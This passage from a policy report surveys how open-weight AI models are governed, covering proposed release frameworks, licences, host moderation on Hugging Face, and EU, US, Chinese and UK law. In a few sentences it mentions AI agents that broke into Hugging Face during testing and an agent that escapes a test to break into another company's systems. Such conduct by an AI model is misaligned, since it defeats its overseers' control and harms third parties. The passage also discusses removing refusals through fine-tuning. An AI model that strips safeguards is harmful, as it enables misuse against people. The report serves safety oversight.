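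Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which more capable models must meet stricter conditions before release. In future, some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are now. Özcan and colleagues divide the work among three groups. Developers, investors and suppliers of infrastructure build AI systems or make them possible. Government AI safety institutes and other experts assess the systems and define the thresholds. Public bodies regulate how people use the models and prepare society for the risks.

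Under this division, OpenAI would not have set the acceptable level of risk for gpt-oss itself. But the standards don't exist yet, and Özcan and colleagues accept that formal international standards take too long to write. In the meantime, they want institutes to test models against specific threats and to adopt "safety cases", in which a developer makes a precise claim about safety and supports it with evidence and argument.

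Tse and colleagues leave the release decision with the developer, whose duties depend on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring. A model that matches them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests and self-regulation.

That scale could prove too lenient. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by months, so a developer could argue that most of its releases deserve light treatment even as they gain dangerous abilities. GLM-5.3 could write browser exploits while six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3 and co-wrote the framework, would benefit from a lenient reading. However, the framework also sets absolute limits, or "red lines", for unacceptable outcomes, and it would have to rely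 mainly on these to restrict dangerous releases. Tse and colleagues also think an ability that is tolerable in a closed model can be too dangerous in an open one.

### Licences and use policies

Developers can also set conditions on what others do with a model after its release. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 85% stated a licence. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model.

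Popular models were not better documented than others. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related terms in their documentation. This measure is crude, because documentation can warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test. Chae and colleagues found that such vague warnings were common.

They propose three changes:

- A "safety card" would state which other models shaped this one, how it acquired its refusals, and how it behaves when people realistically try to misuse it.
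- Developers would adopt standard use policies instead of each writing its own.
- A new licence would include the use policy, so that it binds people who download the model.

The last change Chae and colleagues propose is to rewrite Apache 2.0 to cover models and their outputs, with the use policy attached. Of the 500 models, 61.4% have permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use. Alibaba publishes most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but has a separate usage policy that the model cards don't mention. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence's broad permission may override such a policy, and that US courts tend to doubt terms that a website merely links to. A model under the new licence would no longer count as open source, because the Open Source Initiative does not allow a licence to exclude fields of use.

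The main problem with licences is enforcing them. They usually rest on copyright, which may not cover weights because no human wrote them. Özcan and colleagues also cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence forbade it. Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits would often fail or never be filed. They would rely more on making users acknowledge the rules before downloading, letting the community report violations, and having hubs remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

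This reply shifts much of the work to the host. Chae and colleagues also leave the question of how to measure whether their scheme reduces misuse to future research. Better cards and licences would probably help honest companies choose models and give hubs clearer grounds for removing some, but a swindler would ignore the cards and licences.

### Modifiers and deployers

Releasing a model's weights does not pass on the developer's internal controls, so Tse and colleagues want those who modify, host or deploy the model to set up their own. They draw on earlier work by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, which also gave each of these groups a distinct role in reducing risk.

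A modifier has both the original model and the new version, so it can send the same 500 harmful requests to each and compare how often each refuses. At 100 tokens per request and 500 per answer, the two runs would cost about $2 in total at the hosted price of DeepSeek V4 Pro, although someone would also have to judge the answers. If the original refused 475 requests and the new version refused 400, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

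Many people who modify models are hobbyists, and those who remove safeguards on purpose won't report themselves. Requiring modifiers to compare their version with the original would still catch cases where they weakened safeguards by accident. The requirement could apply only to modifiers who offer their models for commercial use, which would spare most hobbyists.

Deployers see the finished product. Tse and colleagues regard deployers and the hubs as the main remaining places to check who is using an open-weight model and monitor what they do. A small shop that can't evaluate a language model can still ask the modifier for test results. It can also decide which records and tools the assistant can access, which takes no knowledge of the weights. Duties on deployers do nothing about a criminal who runs a model at home, because the criminal is then the deployer.

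### Hosts, and the example of Hugging Face

Hugging Face already has rules that would cover much of the harm described so far. Its content policy forbids content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action". ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reproduces the policy's wording from May 2026 in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

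Hugging Face can remove content and suspend or close accounts. The August 2026 version of its content policy also requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that people use their content to generate child abuse or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. This makes uploaders responsible for checks before release, but it appears to apply only to users in Australia.

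An outside company scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The site depends heavily on complaints to find models that behave harmfully. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This makes the process more transparent, but it can draw attention to a harmful model before anyone removes it.

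Enforcement is uneven. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that was advertised for attacks, but it left similar models online. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another version without safeguards, which users could download after accepting conditions.

If the company judges a model mainly by its stated purpose, an uploader could comply by changing the model's name without changing its weights. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* describes a broader test for sexual and extremist material, which considers how a project is configured as well as how its makers market it. That test is harder to evade but takes more work to apply.

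A rule based on purpose would not explain why openly advertised attack models stayed up, and the difficulty of finding them doesn't explain it well either. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, with explicit file names that a text search could have found. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that only 3% of the hosted image tools in AI Forensics' study had any moderation.

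Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes consent as central to the policy. Consent is enough to judge a model made to undress a real person, but it offers less guidance on a model that does not refuse requests, which a security researcher may use lawfully and a criminal may use against people who are not yet known. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of such models do not outweigh the risks, according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. The developer of one safeguard-removal tool replies that most of the demand comes from legitimate research.

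Strict hosts may also push users to other hosts. Civitai gave uploaders brief notice before its ban on models of real people took effect. 404 Media reported that users organised on the chat service Discord to copy the models to Hugging Face. Hosts could give less warning and share the hashes of files they remove so that others can block them, though uploaders could evade hash matching by altering a file slightly.

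Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face will make it harder for Hugging Face to claim that it can't afford the checks. Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company had agreed to pay $12.93 billion. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Running one hacking test on each of the site's 200 most popular models would cost about $136,000 in total, or 0.001% of the purchase price.

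Huang promises that the site will stay open to every developer's models and says Nvidia can help improve the site's safety and model evaluation. He does not say which models the site will refuse to host. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and has published more than 500 models of its own on the site, so it would be judging its own products and those of its customers and competitors. That is a good reason to have outsiders run or review the tests.

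### Data publishers and providers of computing power

Data publishers can remove illegal or hazardous material before anyone trains on it. For sensitive data, the most developed proposal is from Bloomfield and colleagues, who want governments to introduce graded access to new biological data. The main concern is that this could slow medical research, which the proposal's exemption for outbreaks would only partly address.

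A broad duty to check ordinary web data would be too demanding for publishers. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not established which training material gives a model which abilities, so a publisher cannot predict what others will build. It can still check for known abuse images and publish hashes. LAION did both when it reissued its dataset, with help from child-protection organisations, so these steps are feasible even for a non-profit.

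Companies that rent out chips know who their customers are, but usually not what they are training. Tse and colleagues describe an early idea that would give those who control the hardware a larger role. Developers would encrypt the weights and manage the keys on the chips, so that nobody could run or change a model without authorisation. Nobody has demonstrated this with a leading model.

Without such technology, a rental company would have to inspect customers' data to tell a harmful fine-tuning job from a harmless one, since both might cost $15. Larger jobs are easier to notice. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100 chips, so requiring rental companies to verify customers who rent that many would cover the largest models without burdening most users. This rule would miss smaller models and anyone who owns a suitable GPU.

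### Governments

Özcan and colleagues want government institutes, which have no model to sell, to lead in defining risk thresholds and test methods. They warn that the European Union could otherwise end up with two standards, a strict one for closed models and a lax one for equally capable open-weight models.

However, institutes have different priorities. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues judged that the British institute was committed to the safety of the most advanced models, while Singapore's was more interested in particular applications. They were unsure what the American institute would do. They recommend closer cooperation, because once one country lets a developer publish a model, people anywhere can download it. Even with cooperation, a government with the power to block releases could use it to favour domestic companies.

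### The case against burdening open developers

Tests cost small groups more relative to what they spend on their models. A million-dollar worst-case test would add about 9% to the $11 million in computing that Kimi K2.5 may have needed. For a university group that trained a model for $100,000, the same test would cost ten times as much as the model.

Chae and colleagues also consider the worry that compulsory disclosure burdens small competitors and, like privacy notices, often informs nobody. They reply that the people who read model cards are technically skilled, and that duties can increase with risk. The first reply is weak when the reader is a small retailer, but the second is sound. Tse and colleagues' lighter treatment of less capable models would spare most university groups.

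Heavy duties could also concentrate power. If only the richest companies can afford to publish models, others can't compete, and speakers of less common languages may lose models that large companies have little reason to build. Huang defends open weights on similar grounds, though Nvidia has a commercial interest in them. Governments could reduce this problem by testing models at public expense.

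Finally, strict rules in one country may move development to another. OpenAI was cautious about releasing gpt-oss, but Chinese competitors soon published similar models anyway. A national rule for developers could therefore put domestic companies at a disadvantage and still leave capable models available to everyone. This is a reason to place some duties on hosts and deployers, which a country can often regulate even when the developer is abroad. It is a weaker reason to excuse developers altogether, because foreign developers do not always publish as fast as they can. Z.ai, for example, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety work.

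### A weakened safeguard in the retailer's assistant

Suppose the developer in the furniture retailer's example trained its base model not to reveal personal details. The modifier then fine-tuned the model on sample conversations in which shop staff freely read out delivery addresses, and didn't notice that this had undone the developer's training. A man asks the retailer's assistant about his former partner's order, gets her new address and goes to her home.

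| Proposal | Who would check what | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | The developer tests the base model against thresholds that outside experts define | Only if the tests covered accidental weakening by later users |
| Framework (Tse and colleagues) | The developer tests likely altered versions, and the modifier, hub and retailer each have their own controls | Probably, if the modifier compared the two versions |
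| Safety cards and licences (Chae and colleagues) | The developer and modifier document their models' origins, refusals and known failures, and the hub acts on violations | Probably, if the hub or retailer insisted on a completed card |

The modifier should have had the first duty to check, since it knew what it had changed and could have compared the versions for a few dollars. The retailer should have had the second, since it could have limited the assistant to the logged-in customer's orders, which would have protected the woman whatever the model did. The developer could have helped by publishing its test requests and warning that fine-tuning weakens refusals. The hub could have asked for the modifier's results, but it could not have tested every upload itself. The university group that published the data and the company that rented out the chips could not realistically have foreseen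 the fault.

If the modifier had removed the safeguard on purpose, its own tests would not have protected anyone, and the retailer's limits on the assistant would have mattered most. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible for deliberate, harmful changes to open-weight models.

The party that should carry out the checks is also not necessarily the one that should compensate the woman. A two-person firm may have no money, while the retailer profited from the assistant and chose to give it access to every customer's address. She would therefore be more likely to get compensation from the retailer, which could then try to recover part of it from the modifier.

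## What does the law require, and of whom?

In early December 2026, the law required few of the checks that experts propose. The European Union and California had binding rules for developers of large models. The US federal government had a voluntary programme, and members of Congress had made three major proposals. Most of these rules apply to the company that trains the original model. Those who modify, host or deploy it have fewer duties, and a person who publishes a dataset has almost none.

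### Developers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of "general-purpose" models. Under guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces these duties, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required developers to:

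- keep technical documentation for regulators
- inform companies that build on the model about what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. An open-weight model licensed only for research does not qualify.

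The Act requires safety tests only for models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Their developers must test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 58% of that and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took over six times the threshold. The Act therefore would not automatically require Moonshot to test Kimi K2.5 for dangerous abilities, although anyone can download and alter it. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

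The Commission could not punish breaches of these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The larger amount applies, so the limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

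The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026).

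Both companies mainly offer closed models, which they could withdraw within hours. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve much less once people had downloaded it.

Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models a company never releases. This matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

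### Developers in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agree (PBS, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order encourages early access but does not require it. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing new models. The clause does not distinguish between open and closed models, though the review programme apparently excludes open-weight ones.

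The government has used other powers to restrict particular models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Khawam thinks export controls can still help with open-weight models, which nobody can switch off, but only if the government applies them at the right points.

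According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced AI models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Some states have written requirements for AI developers into law. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

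SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it. But its training compute threshold is ten times the EU's and about 17 times the estimated compute used to train Kimi K2.5. Even GPT-5 would fall below it if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Incident reports are likely to reveal less about open-weight models, since a developer cannot see what happens to downloaded copies.

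New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, and all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

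Such a law can hold a developer to its promises, but the developer largely decides what to promise. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that California legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them.

### Three proposals in Congress

All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

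| Proposal | Who would test models | What a developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government staff inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards before internal or outside use |

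Hashim and colleagues mention no special rule for open weights in the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI draft or the FRONTIER Act. But the timing of a government decision would matter more for open-weight models. Under the MONITOR Act, the government would decide while the developer still had the only copy. The SAFE AI draft would also require tests before release, but its emergency power to halt a dangerous model would do little once people had downloaded the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish unless the government intervened, so the regulator would have to notice the danger before publication.

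The original FRONTIER Act, from July, set duties according to the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). One sponsor said it focused on a "handful of companies". This approach would protect universities and small firms from heavy costs, but it would not cover a small group that made a large company's open model more dangerous.

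The July bill was also meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" and says violations would carry civil penalties.

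Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which means June 2028 at the earliest. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by three to eight months, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of today's best released models by August 2027. Those measures would then take effect at least ten months too late for models of that ability.

The SAFE AI draft and the other two proposals may not pass. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI draft has one Republican backer, and the others have none.

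A licensing law might also be challenged in court under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system regardless. If courts decided that weights were speech, the government would find it much harder to justify blocking a release in advance than punishing harmful use afterwards.

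### China and the United Kingdom

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must assess its security and register its algorithms with the authorities. The measures exempt technology that companies or universities develop but do not offer to the Chinese public. They therefore cover Z.ai's chatbot, but do not clearly cover model weights that people abroad download and run themselves.

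China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, recognises that flaws in an open model can spread to the systems built on it. The framework is not binding. Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks seems to have been voluntary.

In July 2024, the British government promised a law covering developers of the most powerful models. Ministers were considering requiring developers to submit these models to what is now the AI Security Institute for testing, but they postponed the bill in 2025. The institute's tests of unreleased models have relied on agreements with developers.

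Britain has moved faster on child abuse imagery. The Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025 contained a new offence of possessing, making or distributing AI tools designed to produce such images. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce them. Without that permission, a tester who produced an image could be committing a crime. This is one of the few proposals that deal directly with the image models people share on hubs.

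### Modifiers

The AI Act treats some of those who modify a model as developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they count as developers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and their duties cover only the modification. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the guidelines containing this rule are not binding, though they will guide enforcement. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the threshold as an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could depart from it.

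Someone modifying Kimi K2.5 would reach the threshold at

5.8 × 10²⁴ / 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

That much compute would take about 1.3 million hours on an H100 chip and cost $3.7 million at the October rental price. The adversary with a million-dollar budget in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss would fall well below that amount, as would anyone who only wanted to remove a model's refusals.

The threshold makes some sense as a measure of new abilities, which usually take a lot of computing power to add, but it is a poor measure of lost safeguards. A rule meant to catch lost safeguards would have to be based on what the modifier had changed, or require testing whether the new version still refused harmful requests.

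A broader rule would also burden many people who modify models harmlessly, and some lawmakers have tried to avoid this problem in other fields. California legislators revised a bill on age checks to exempt people who distribute an operating system under a licence that lets others copy, share and modify it. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) presents this change as a model and argues that people's duties should match what they know and control. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, similarly excludes most free software supplied outside commercial activity.

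Slater's principle is a good reason not to require people who modify a model to monitor every later user, but it doesn't rule out asking them to run an inexpensive test before they upload their version.

### Deployers and hosts

Under the AI Act, a business that uses an AI system is a deployer, and a business that builds one and runs it under its own name is a provider. The furniture retailer would probably be a provider of its assistant, even though somebody else made the model. As a provider, it would have had to ensure since August 2026 that shoppers knew they were talking to a machine. 高 explains that deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system analyses their emotions. These duties apply whether the underlying model is open or closed.

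Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Deployers must follow the system's instructions, have people oversee it and monitor how it works. But the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the rules for most of these systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. National enforcement is also behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

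From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not apply to its bans. The ban clearly applies to an app that undresses people in photographs. It is less clear how it applies to an add-on file for generating images of one woman, because the file produces nothing until someone combines it with a base model.

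A hub such as Hugging Face also falls under the EU's Digital Services Act. It must give people a way to report illegal content, and it can become liable if it knows about such content and does not act. These rules do not require it to test every upload.

The United States has a narrower rule for hosts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025 according to Steptoe (2025), makes it a crime to publish sexual images of identifiable people without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But the Act covers only the images, so a victim could have a picture removed while the model that made it remained online.

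### Who can be sued?

A person who uses an altered model for fraud or hacking is responsible under ordinary law, no matter who trained it. Trump's order tells the Attorney General to prioritize such cases, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). But victims often cannot find the criminal, or the criminal has no money, so they may want to sue the developer, modifier, host or deployer instead.

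In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer, but the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. So a hobbyist who uploads an altered model would usually not be liable. A company that builds the model into a product it sells could be liable, even if the defect came from the hobbyist's version.

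A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (October 2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Benifei, including how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to a system.

No US federal law settles who is liable for harm caused by an altered model, so victims mostly have to rely on state negligence and product liability law. A developer can argue that the person who removed the safeguards caused the harm, and the victim can reply that the developer should have expected someone to remove them. The victim's argument gets stronger as evidence accumulates that people routinely remove safeguards.

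Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another person was at fault. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from many claims over what their users post, but courts have not settled whether it protects a site that distributes a harmful model.

The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This applies more clearly to an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems than to a model that does exactly what a criminal asks after the criminal has removed its refusals.

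The woman whose address the retailer's assistant gave to her former partner might have a simpler claim. If the retailer operates in the EU, data protection law makes it responsible for how it handles customers' details, and she can seek compensation if it breaks that law. She would not need to prove which company had weakened the model.

### Where the duties run out

Suppose someone anonymously removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uploads the result. The change falls far below the EU's threshold for placing obligations on people who modify models. The site hosting the model can delete the file, but the law may not require it to, because the file has many lawful uses. If a criminal later uses a copy, investigators may find the criminal but not the uploader.

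Foreign developers are easier to identify but can be hard to punish. The AI Act applies to any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there, but developers of open-source models are exempt unless the models pose systemic risk. The Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no office or customers in Europe, though it could still put pressure on European companies that use the model.

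These rules mostly do not cover datasets. The AI Act requires a model's developer to summarise the training data, but it does not require whoever published the data to check it for planted text. The Act would not have required LAION to test its links or publish hashes before release. Ordinary criminal law covers child abuse images, and copyright and privacy law cover some other material.

Specialised biological models fall into a similar gap. Evo 2 generates DNA sequences, not language or pictures, so it does not meet the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model, however much computing power its developers used. They chose to leave some data on viruses out of its training, but under that test, the Act's rules for general-purpose models would not have required them to.
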